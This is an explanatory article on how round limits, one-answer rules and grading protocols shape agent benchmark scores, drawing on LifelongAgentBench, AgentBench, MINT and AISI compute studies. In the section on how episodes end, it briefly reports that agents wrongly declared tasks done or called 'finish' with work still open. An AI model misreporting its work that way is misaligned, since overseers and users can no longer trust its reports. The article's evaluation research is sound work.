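# Agent benchmarks with few rounds and one final answer: how the test protocol shapes the score

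## What these benchmarks are and why they limit the agent

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether a language model can get something done rather than answer from memory. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a database, a command line or a web browser, and shows it the result of each call so it can choose the next one. In many agent benchmarks, the agent gets a small number of exchanges with its tools, submits one final answer that it cannot change, and passes or fails. Its score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

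*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday sample task in which the agent must use a database table named Olympic Medals to find the total number of medals that the United States won. Suppose the agent first requests and gets the column names. It then asks for the row "United States" and gets nothing, because the table lists the country as "USA". It corrects the query, finds the total and submits it.

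The database here is the environment. The harness is the program that passes the question to the model, runs each query, returns the rows and keeps count. A round is one message from the agent plus the environment's reply, and an episode is one whole attempt, from the first prompt to the verdict. The harness ends the episode after a fixed number of rounds, called the round limit. A round limit is one kind of budget; other budgets count money, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The agent commits when it submits its figure, and this ends the episode. A grader, here a few lines of code that hold the correct number, then returns a pass or a fail.

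Some graders ignore what the agent says. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. What matters is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking the database is state grading, and checking the submitted answer is answer grading.

People use the word "harness" loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes a broad use, which covers everything except the model, and a narrower one, which excludes the "scaffolding". The scaffolding consists of the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the rules for what the model remembers between steps. Anthropic distinguishes the harness that runs and grades the test from the one that turns the model into an agent, and adds that any score measures the model and its agent harness together.

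Rounds are also called turns, steps or iterations, and papers don't always count them the same way. *AgentCompass* (2026) defines a step as one model message, any tool call in it and the result, which matches the definition of a round above. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) counts one tool call and its output as a turn, so the two counts agree only when the model makes one call per message. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) sets the same 30-turn cap on four benchmarks, but one of them, AppWorld, accepts several calls per turn, so 30 turns there can include far more than 30 actions. *PAST-Bench* (2026) sets an outer limit of 25 turns on its tasks, but within a single benchmark step an agent runs its own loop, which for some agents can reach 50 iterations or more.

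### Three rules that can vary separately

Benchmarks in this format limit the agent to a few rounds, accept one final answer that it cannot change, and grade that answer as pass or fail. These three rules often appear together, but benchmark designers have changed each one without changing the others.

The round limit is the easiest to change. *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts a new run for each limit from one to five turns, with the same tasks and test of success. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research workflows, does the same with limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls.

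MINT also has a low turn limit but does not make the first answer final. The agent gets two attempts. If the first is wrong, a simulated user says so, and the agent can use its remaining turns to find another answer.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) changed the answer rule while keeping the cap at ten turns, so the cap alone doesn't describe most of what differed between its settings. In one setting, "Try Again", the harness checks the result of every action and stops as soon as one is right. The agent never has to decide when to stop, and a wrong attempt uses up only one turn. In another setting, the agent decides when to stop and is prompted with ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo solved 47.3% of the database tasks under Try Again and 58.7% under ReAct. On command-line tasks, it solved 46.5% under Try Again and 20.5%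 under ReAct. The prompts changed along with the stopping rule, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the stopping rule alone.

*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports two grades for the same episodes in WebShop, a simulated online store that scores each purchase from 0 to 100 by how well it matches the request. One is the average score, and the other is a success rate that counts only a perfect 100. An agent that buys the right jacket in the wrong colour gets partial credit in the average but doesn't count as a success. The difference between such grades can be large. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.0 scored 58.5% with partial credit on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional office work, and passed 42.7% of the tasks outright.

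### From text games to LifelongAgentBench

Language agents already worked in a loop of acting and observing before large language models. Researchers tested them in text games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command. Liu and colleagues name TextWorld, Jericho and LIGHT as the dominant environments of that period, when agents relied on BERT, an earlier and smaller kind of language model, and on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. They object that such games often offered a closed list of actions and tested mostly common sense. A descendant of these games, ALFWorld, simulates a household in text, where an agent might have to put a pan on the dining table. It is part of both MINT and AgentBench and still appears in papers from 2026.

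The other half came from coding tests. These could already be graded objectively, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but they weren't interactive. The model read an instruction and wrote the code once. Yang and colleagues took three such datasets, with 200 command-line tasks, 1,034 database questions and 117 Python problems, and put each in an isolated computer system where the agent could run code, read the output and revise.

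They described the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting on a state it can see only in part. The state is the file system or the database, and the observation is the output of the last command. The agent receives a single reward when it issues a special "submit" action in the final state. The reward can take any value from 0 to 1, but only a reward of exactly 1 counts towards the success rate. The format adds little else beyond a cap on turns.

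AgentBench appeared the same year and widened the range of tasks. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments: an operating system, a database, a knowledge graph (a store of facts linked into a network), a card game, lateral thinking puzzles, ALFWorld's household, web shopping and web browsing. Their table lists expected lengths from 5 rounds for database and shopping tasks to 35 for household tasks, though their text gives 50 as the upper end. Only some of the eight environments fit the strict format. AgentBench scores the operating system, database and household tasks by success rate, but it scores the puzzles, for instance, by how much of the hidden story the agent has uncovered when its rounds run out.

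*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses three of the same kinds of environment (database, operating system and knowledge graph) and gives the same reward in all of them, 1 for success or 0 for failure, once the agent submits a final answer. The paper tests whether an agent improves by carrying experience from one task to the next, and uses the strict protocol only to measure this. A side effect of the protocol is "failure to commit", one of the common failures the paper lists, in which the agent carries out several operations but never submits anything.

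### Why designers set limits

Cost is the most obvious reason for limiting the agent, and some designers state it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* caps each run at 40 turns, partly to limit the model provider's charges and partly to match the norms of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or just under $2 each. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of patient advocacy, a single pass over 47 tasks costs from $9 to $257, depending on the model.

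An episode's cost grows faster than its number of rounds, because the harness normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every round. If each round adds *m* tokens, the model reads *m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. That is 15*m* for five rounds, 55*m* for ten and 1,275*m* for fifty. Bills grow more slowly if the provider discounts repeated text or the harness trims the history, as AgentBench's does at 3,500 tokens.

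In 2023, benchmark designers mostly saved money by cutting tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated that one dataset of 7,405 questions would need 37,000 model calls at five turns per question, and they kept only 586 of the 29,307 items they had gathered. They set the limit at five turns because that was about what fitted into 4,096 tokens, the most text that many models could then take in at once. That reason no longer holds, but *When Should Agents Think?* still stops its agents at 30 turns, even though it allows 262,144 tokens, 64 times as many.

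A shared limit also makes models easier to compare. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on search agents, argues for counting turns rather than minutes because faster hardware or a less busy server shortens the clock time without changing how many turns of reasoning the agent gets. This argument supports turns as the unit, but only indirectly supports having a cap. Restarts can undermine the comparison. *Glasseek* reports that evaluations of open-source models often wipe the agent's memory and restart it whenever it hits the turn limit. With *K* episodes of *B* turns the real budget is *KB*, so a 100-turn limit with four restarts is a 500-turn limit. *PAST-Bench* deliberately gives up equal limits. It keeps the underlying model constant and lets each agent program stop by its own rule, at 30 iterations for one and 50 for another, so its results also reflect differences in stopping rules.

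Agents also get stuck. Yang and colleagues found that late turns often repeated earlier actions. MINT's harness tells the agent how many steps and answers it has left, and Wang and colleagues say they added this reminder to stop endless tool-calling. They state this purpose only for the reminder, but we can safely infer that the cap serves as a backstop, since any cap ends a loop.

*BABA-Bench* gives a different reason for its limit of 150 actions, which is to prevent brute force. An agent with unlimited actions could keep trying until something worked, so its score would be a poor measure of planning. Allowing more than one answer creates a similar problem. A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, and a second guess among the remaining three raises the overall chance to 50%. Because MINT allows two answers, Wang and colleagues removed items on which random guessing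 does well, such as multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options.

Finally, one might defend accepting only one answer by comparing the task to work in which mistakes are expensive, such as paying a refund or sending a contract. That comparison hardly justifies limiting how much the agent can look up beforehand, since a careful person would look up more. The defense is also an inference from practice, and the designers' own appeals to realism tend to support letting the agent correct its answer. Wang and colleagues justify the second attempt by picturing a user who can't solve the problem but can say that an answer is wrong, and Yang and colleagues start from the fact that programmers write, run and fix code.

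### Limits in 2026

Round limits now range from three, in LifelongAgentBench, to several hundred. *EpiBench* is near the low end, with 5 to 15 tool calls. *AgentPerturb* (2026) sets a limit of 200 turns on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark graded pass or fail. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* allows 300 turns on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, it sets an eight-hour time limit and no turn limit.

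These numbers depend on the evaluation at least as much as on the benchmark. The same paper gives agents 250 steps and four hours on APEX-Agents, while *AgentPerturb* lists no turn limit for that benchmark and stops each episode after 30 minutes.

Whether a limit is tight depends on the task. The clinical security evaluation allowed 40 turns, which was generous because its reference solution takes six to eight steps and the two models with reported turn counts never used more than 28. In *EpiBench*, a limit of five tool calls often cut agents off before they had finished gathering evidence.

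## One episode, from the first round to the verdict

An episode of LifelongAgentBench's database task is easy to follow because the task allows only three rounds and a single prompt contains all the rules. The agent gets a request about one table, along with the table's name and column headings. The request may be a question, such as which vehicles are available, listed from most to least expensive, or a change, such as adding a payment of 75 by member 102.

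In each round, the agent explains its thinking and then chooses between two actions. With Operation, it sends one statement in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. The harness runs the statement and returns the rows it found, an error message, or an empty list if the statement changed the table. With Answer, the agent submits its final answer. The SQL must be inside a marked code block, and the answer must follow the words "Final Answer". A message that follows neither format fails the task immediately. Otherwise, the episode ends when the agent submits its answer or, in the prompt's words, when "the number of rounds reaches 3".

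Grading depends on whether the request asks a question or calls for a change to the database. For a question, the harness compares the submitted rows with a reference answer, and both the rows and the columns must be in the right order. For a change, the harness ignores the submitted text. It computes a hash of the database, a short code that changes when the contents change, and compares it with the hash of the correct version.

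### The loop and its design choices

The prompt and the transcripts that Zheng and colleagues publish together imply roughly this loop:

```
rounds = 0
submitted = nothing
loop:
    message = agent(history)
    if message fits neither form:
        return FAIL                     # FORMAT: no second try
    if message is an Answer:
        submitted = its rows
        leave loop                      # ROUND: answering is free
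    if rounds == 3:
        leave loop                      # limit reached
    result = run the SQL statement
    add message and result to history
    rounds = rounds + 1                 # ROUND: one operation + its result

if the request was a question:
    return submitted == reference rows          # GRADE: the answer
else:
    return hash(database) == reference hash     # GRADE: the state
```

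The prompt implies that answering uses one of the three rounds, but the transcripts suggest that it doesn't. In Error Cases 3 and 4, the agent sent three operations, got three results, and then wrote a fourth message. Both times this was another query, and the episode ended without a reply. Asking the agent for a fourth message would make little sense if the harness couldn't accept an answer there, so the agent probably gets three operations plus an answer. An agent that took the prompt literally would stop after two operations to save the last round for its answer, losing one of its three operations.

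OpenJarvis' *lifelong_agent_env*, an open-source reimplementation of the benchmark, instead counts every message from the agent, including the answer, so a limit of three would leave only two operations. *EvoDisco* (2026), a paper on agent memory, changes the limit itself, allowing 15 steps on both the database and the operating-system tasks. Two scores on "LifelongAgentBench" can therefore come from tests with different limits and different ways of counting rounds.

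The original limit for operating-system tasks is five rounds. In each round, the agent either sends a script of Linux commands or declares that it is finished. Most of these tasks need 9 to 12 commands, which can fit into five rounds only because a script can contain more than one command. In Error Case 7, the agent sent ten lines of commands in its first message. An agent can therefore do far more in five rounds of scripts than in three rounds of single SQL statements.

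For knowledge-graph tasks, Zheng and colleagues give neither a prompt nor a round limit. The reference solutions take 2 to 9 actions. *Learning What to Remember* (2026), which uses all three environments, describes the knowledge-graph task as following AgentBench's protocol, and AgentBench's own version has an expected length of about 15 rounds. A limit of around 15 rounds is therefore a reasonable guess.

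The format rule is also a choice. LifelongAgentBench's software lets researchers add a function that detects an unusable message and asks the agent to rewrite it, but the database prompt rules this out. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about power-grid equipment, allows one automatic retry for formatting. Even so, on questions that compare several devices, only 53% of Gemini-3.6-Flash's final answers had a valid format, against 100% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. On the same questions, 97% of Qwen3.8-Max's answers had a valid format, but none were fully correct.

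A harness can also repair messages itself. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), another power-grid benchmark, converts values of the wrong type when the meaning is clear, and counts each conversion. Command-R, an open model, averaged 51 conversions per run, while the three other language models needed none. Under a rule like LifelongAgentBench's, Command-R's runs would probably have ended at the first value of the wrong type.

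The last choice is what to grade. The operating-system task grades only the state of the machine. The agent passes if an inspection script returns 0, however the episode ended, so in principle it can pass without ever declaring that it has finished. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) applies the same rule to format errors. A reply with no tool call ends the episode without a reminder, but the harness still grades the state that the agent left behind. An agent that did the work and then made a format error can therefore pass, whereas the same error means an immediate fail according to the database prompt in LifelongAgentBench.

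### Why Error Case 1 failed

In Error Case 1, the agent had to list the IDs, holders and types of insurance policies from the most recent effective date to the oldest, starting at the sixth entry and limited to ten. Its first query ended with LIMIT 4 OFFSET 5, which skips five rows and returns the next four. The agent corrected the 4 to 10, got ten rows and submitted them. The harness recorded a completed episode with an incorrect answer.

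Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to "the initial misunderstanding and execution of an inaccurate query". They write that this required an extra interaction and showed unstable reasoning.

This explanation doesn't hold if the grader works as Zheng and colleagues describe. The grader compares the submitted rows with the reference rows and doesn't check earlier queries. The agent also stayed within its limit, using two operations before it answered. Its ten submitted rows match the second query's output value for value, and Zheng and colleagues themselves say that this query satisfied the task's requirements.

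Something must therefore have differed between those ten rows and the reference, or gone wrong in the comparison. The transcript doesn't include the reference, so the cause remains open, but there are a few candidates:

- The reference could be wrong. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reference queries, and people checked only a tenth of the tasks by hand.
- Some policies could share an effective date. SQL doesn't fix the order of tied rows, so two correct queries can return them in different orders, and an exact comparison would reject one. The IDs in the output run neatly from 6 to 15, which tied dates could produce, but so could a table that was already in date order.
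- The comparison code could have mishandled a value, for example by treating the number 6 and the text "6" as different.

Two of the other published explanations have similar problems. In Error Case 2, the agent has to return five entries starting from the third, and it writes LIMIT 2, 5. Zheng and colleagues call this a misuse of the syntax and say that it should have been LIMIT 5 OFFSET 2. In MySQL, the database program used here, the two mean the same thing. The real mistake came next, when the agent "corrected" the clause to LIMIT 3, 5, which skips one row too many, and submitted the result. (It had also sorted the rows in a way that the question didn't ask for, so even its first result might not have matched.)

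In Error Case 5, Zheng and colleagues say that the agent failed because it put two SQL statements in one message. But the harness accepted that message and returned an empty list. The episode ended one message later, when the agent wrote "Action: Answer" without the words "Final Answer", so that omission is the more likely violation.

These are only a few cases, and interpreting them differently wouldn't change the success rates. But the agent in Error Case 1 found and fixed its own mistake, so the case is poor evidence of unstable reasoning.

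### How an episode can end

Error Cases 1 and 2 end in the most ordinary way, with a wrong answer in the right format, but Error Case 4 ends with no answer. The task was to find the total tax owed under each of two statuses, and the agent's first query returned the correct two rows. The agent then rewrote the query twice to handle sorting when totals are equal, although these totals were different. It got the same two rows each time and was still rewriting the query when the episode ended.

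Command-R did something similar in the tests by Mylonas and colleagues, where agents look for the most dangerous pairs of power-line failures. It found 13% of the 20 worst pairs on average, but it submitted a report in only one of eight runs, so its submitted and checked answers covered 2%. Benchmarks differ in how they treat unfinished work.

LifelongAgentBench still counts an episode as a success if the agent reaches the limit without committing but the database is already correct. This rule can only help with requests for a change, since a question needs a submitted answer.

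Error Case 3 seems to contradict that rule. The agent had to raise certain hourly wages by 15%. It made the update in its third operation, then tried to check its work and ran out of rounds. Zheng and colleagues describe its operations as sound and correct, and attribute the failure to the missing commitment. Under their rule, a correct table should have passed without it. Either the update left the table different from the reference, or the harness didn't apply the rule.

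Some benchmarks instead require the agent to report that it has finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, the model Qwen3.5-9B reached the required state in 33.1% of 1,000 episodes but got credit in only 23.4%.

A format violation can end an episode even sooner. In Error Case 6, the agent had to add the payment by member 102. It wrote the same SQL statement as the reference solution but failed on its first message because it left out the code block around the statement.

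The last way an episode can end is context overflow, in which the conversation grows too long for the model to read. In Error Case 7, the agent had to write some details about a Linux machine to a log file. Its script included a command that lists every file on the machine, which produced more than four million characters of output. The episode ended after the first of its five rounds.

Zheng and colleagues put crashes of the test software and hardware memory shortages in a separate category. *AGIBenchmark* also separates server errors, which it treats as infrastructure faults, from endings caused by the model, including time limits, which it counts in the total.

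### How common each ending is

Zheng and colleagues don't report how often each ending occurred, but Liu and colleagues did for AgentBench in 2023. The table gives their figures for five of the eight environments, as percentages of episodes. The "limit reached" category also includes agents that kept repeating themselves for many turns. The small remainder of episodes ended in context overflow.

| Environment | Completed | Limit reached | Invalid format | Invalid action |
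|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Household | 13.1 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 |

"Completed" means only that the episode ended normally. Three quarters of the operating-system episodes ended that way, yet the average success rate across all the models was 10.8%. AgentBench scores the puzzles by progress, so the 82.5% for puzzles isn't a failure rate either.

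More than half of the database episodes ended because the agent's output failed the format check. Liu and colleagues note that the check was strict and allowed no retry, and they suggest that some models fell back on similar formats from their training data. In the household tasks, the agent had to pick from a long list of permitted actions and often wrote one that wasn't on it. These figures are for models from 2023, many of which were small and weak even then.

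*Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, ran 450 episodes per model in its standard setting, each limited to 150 decisions. GPT-6 Astra reached that limit in 3% of episodes, Gemini-4-Argon in none and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 36%. Gemini-4-Argon ended 91% of its episodes itself, after about 33 decisions on average. A separate limit on simulated time ended some episodes, including 11% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

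Across six models in *ICLWorld* (2026), the step limit ended between 0% and 4% of failed robot runs. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs. The pattern is similar in *BABA-Bench*, which tests patient advocacy. Of its 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended when the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and 21% reached the action limit. One model, Inkling, used up all its actions in 54% of its runs.

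In most of these recent tests, a failed episode ends because the agent stops on its own. These results don't establish a trend since 2023, because the tasks differ and limits of 150 leave far more room than limits of three or five. The figures also don't measure how often a current model would run out of rounds or break the format on a three-round database task.

### Learning the task or learning the protocol

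The format rule also matters for LifelongAgentBench's best-known result, which comes from replay. Replay means putting transcripts of the agent's recent successes into the prompt for the next task. With 64 transcripts, Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B went from 19% to 78% on the database tasks. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B scored 74% without replay and gained almost nothing from it.

| Model | No replay | 1 success | 4 successes | 16 successes | 64 successes |
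|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 71% | 76% | 74% | out of memory |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |

Llama-3.1-8B may have learned a lot about databases from its earlier tasks. Or it may already have been able to write most of the SQL, and the examples mainly taught it how to use the harness. Every replayed transcript is a success. The one in Error Case 5's prompt demonstrates the complete protocol, with a question about animal check-ups, a query in the right form, the rows the query returned and a correctly written final answer.

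The first four examples add 54 of the 59 points and the next 60 add only five, which supports the second reading. The tasks draw on 22 SQL skills, which four examples are unlikely to cover, but all the tasks share the same protocol. Each task also gets a new table, so the agent can't reuse facts from an earlier one. Llama-3.1-8B levels off close to where Qwen2.5-7B started.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues put each of 16 examples in its own prompt and combined the answers by voting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 75%, compared with 61% when all 16 examples were in one prompt. The model apparently didn't need to see many examples together, although voting also removes some random errors.

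A rough calculation gives the share of episodes that the protocol would have to block if replay taught nothing else. Let *f* be the share of Llama-3.1-8B's episodes without replay that failed because of the protocol, and let *q* be its success rate once the protocol is no longer a problem. If the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others, then 0.19 = (1 − *f*)*q*. If replay taught only the protocol, *q* is 0.78 and *f* is 1 − 0.19/0.78, or about 76%.

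That is high but not absurd. In AgentBench's database task, 61% of episodes ended in an invalid format or at the limit. If *f* was also 61% here, *q* would be 0.49, and learning the protocol would have raised the score from 19% to 49%, which is about half of the 59 points. The 61% comes from other models under a different prompt, so this is only an illustration.

There is also evidence that examples teach more than the protocol. Zheng and colleagues sorted database tasks by difficulty and found that eight examples raised the success rate from 49% to 62% on hard tasks but only from 70% to 75% on easy ones. If examples taught only the protocol, the hard tasks shouldn't benefit more. But the paper doesn't name the model, and it can't be Llama-3.1-8B under the same conditions, because all the starting scores are far above 19%.

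The results for QwQ-32B complicate both readings. Alibaba built this reasoning model from Qwen2.5-32B, so the two should know similar amounts of SQL. Without replay, QwQ-32B scored 29% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 82%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning of such models fills up the prompt and can interfere with the environment. If so, the 53-point gap probably has little to do with databases. But 32 examples raised QwQ-32B's score only to 31%, so demonstrations don't always fix the problem.

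The replay figures are also noisy. In a separate table for what seems to be the same setting, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51% with one example instead of 41%, and 61% with 16 examples instead of 75%.

Learning the protocol could account for about half to nearly all of the gain, and probably more than half. The harness already records format failures, so comparing their counts with and without replay would narrow this range. A cleaner test would replay one trivial success, such as a query that returns a single row, so that the agent sees the protocol and almost no SQL.

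## How the number of rounds changes the score

If unfinished work counts as a failure, an agent passes a task only when it finishes within the round limit and gives the right answer. Let *T* be the number of rounds the agent needs and *B* the limit. The measured score is then

*S*(*B*) = P(*T* ≤ *B* and the answer is right).

The score equals the share of episodes that finish in time multiplied by the share of those that end with a right answer. A low score can therefore come from unfinished episodes or from wrong answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

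Suppose agent X always needs three rounds and is right 60% of the time, while agent Y always needs five rounds and is right 80% of the time.

| Round limit | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 or more | 60% | 80% |

Agent X beats agent Y by 60 points when the limit is three or four rounds, but Y wins by 20 when the limit is five. The agents are the same in each case, so only the limit explains the reversal.

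Real agents need more rounds for some tasks than for others, so their scores usually rise gradually as the round limit increases. A plot of the success rate against the budget is called a capability curve. METR (2026) treats ability as such a curve, with the budget measured in money, time or tokens.

The formula assumes that the agent behaves the same way whatever the limit is, which is most plausible when the harness enforces the limit without telling the agent. Under this assumption the curve can never fall, because a higher limit only adds episodes that finish. A researcher can also measure the whole curve by running every task once with a generous limit, noting the round in which each success came, and counting how many came within three rounds, within four, and so on. An agent that knows its limit may hurry or answer early, in which case the researcher has to run the tasks separately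 at each limit.

### Rankings that change with the limit

Reversals like the one between X and Y also happen with real models. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on forecasting tasks, such as picking which of four new papers would collect the most citations. The agents worked offline with files of older data, and the harness stopped them after 15, 30 or 50 messages. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the increase in tokens used when the limit rose from 30 to 50 messages.

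| Model | 15 messages | 30 messages | 50 messages | Extra tokens, 30 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.2% | 44.8% | 55.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 55.6% | 53.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 44.3% | 45.0% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 28.2% | 41.2% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 26.1% | 35.1% | 95% |
| GPT-5 nano | 21.7% | 35.1% | 33.9% | 6% |

GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, beats Claude Opus 4.5 at 15 and 30 messages and loses to it at 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 11 points at 30 messages, and at 50 the two are about level. (The suite has roughly 1,100 tasks, so a gap of two points could easily be chance, but gaps of seven or more are unlikely to be.)

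Token use may explain why some models kept improving. Of the 11 models, five increased their token use by more than two thirds between the 30-message and 50-message limits, and their scores rose by 5 to 13 points. The other six increased theirs by at most 35%, and their scores changed by between −2 and +1 points. The formula predicts this pattern if the second group had mostly finished by message 30, because raising the limit doesn't affect an agent that has already stopped.

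### What larger budgets add

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured capability curves, which show how a model's performance changes with its token budget. The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine. The paper also includes results from two of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. The researchers checked whether each curve levelled off before, within or beyond the budget that published evaluations typically use.

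Many scores were still rising at the usual token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. It is unclear from the wording whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was about 22% by 5 million tokens. TerminalBench scores kept improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

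In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only once they had 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. A test that stopped at 5 million tokens would have recorded all of these tasks as failures.

AISI explains the steady rise by the length of the tasks. It compared how long each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve it, using 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law:

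tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A larger token budget lets the agent complete longer tasks, so its score on a benchmark with a mix of task lengths rises smoothly as the budget grows. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens and a one-hour task needs millions. That is a steeper increase than the fitted law gives, since even with *a* = 1 a one-hour task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so the rule is best taken as a very rough guide.

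The token budget also changes the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. AISI's version is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

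These gains are large but smaller than expected from the power law alone. If running out of tokens were the only obstacle, an agent with 20 times the token budget should complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The horizon grew only about sevenfold, so agents probably also fail at longer tasks for other reasons.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different periods. Two evaluators using different token budgets could test the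 same models on the same tasks and disagree considerably about how fast the models are improving.

Each additional token helps less as the budget grows. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate, although its samples were too small to measure the rates precisely. At that pace, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving over the whole range, but after a certain point each doubling added less than the one before.

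On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. An agent giving medical advice can't check its work this way. This explanation fits the results, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways, and AISI lists where and why extra computing helps as an open question.

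### Why rounds and tokens are different budgets

AISI limited tokens, but many agent benchmarks limit rounds instead. A token budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including its private reasoning. A round limit restricts how often the model can see a result and react to it, but not how long it can reason before each message. For example, an agent limited to three queries could use a million tokens on reasoning and still not see what a fourth query would have returned.

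Models given the same number of rounds can use very different amounts of compute. At the 50-message limit in *Proof of Time*, Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly ten times as many tokens as GPT-5.1 (15.0 million against 1.6 million per evaluation run) and scored four points lower. Part of such a gap arises because the harness resends the growing conversation at every round.

Models also differ widely in how many rounds they take when many are allowed. According to *AgentCompass*, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 100 rounds per task on SWE-bench Multilingual, a software benchmark, while DeepSeek-V4-pro averaged 39. A limit of 50 rounds would probably cut off many of Gemini's attempts and far fewer of DeepSeek's. Models that take more rounds don't necessarily score higher. On τ³-bench, which simulates customer service, Gemini averaged 48 rounds and scored 48%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 20 and scored 63%.

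Token limits aren't perfectly equal either, because companies split text into tokens differently and the same conversation can use more tokens with one model than with another. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* therefore treats API charges as the cleaner comparison. GPT-4o cost 2.25 times as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it used about five times as many tokens.

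AISI's numbers therefore can't be used to predict how much a higher round limit would raise a score, such as six queries instead of three on a database benchmark. But raising a round limit should help for the same reason a larger budget does, when some tasks need more than the current limit allows.

### Where extra rounds stop helping

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) shows the same mechanism with a limit on rounds. In each of its 104 tasks, an agent gets a written specification and an empty folder and has to build a complete Python library. The harness then runs the original project's tests. The main score is the average share of tests passed, so an incomplete library can still earn partial credit.

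The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different round limits. Its score rose steadily on easy, medium and hard tasks as the limit increased from 50 to 200 rounds, but barely improved above 200. Without a limit, the model used 182 rounds on average, so the score leveled off at about the length of a typical unlimited attempt.

The number of rounds varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of 64 and a maximum of 394, so perhaps a third of the attempts would have continued past round 200. Those late rounds seem to have added little to the score. The researchers conclude that the main obstacles are reasoning, planning and keeping many files consistent. That is reasonable for this model at limits of 200 rounds or more, but a 50-round limit was clearly an obstacle too.

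The best round limit for one model can be far too low for another. Without a limit, GPT-5 averaged 78 rounds and never used more than 165, while Kimi-k2 averaged 275. Their scores were close, at 21.7% and 22.7%. A limit of 100 rounds would have left most of GPT-5's attempts intact and cut Kimi-k2's average attempt by nearly two thirds, so GPT-5 would probably have scored higher.

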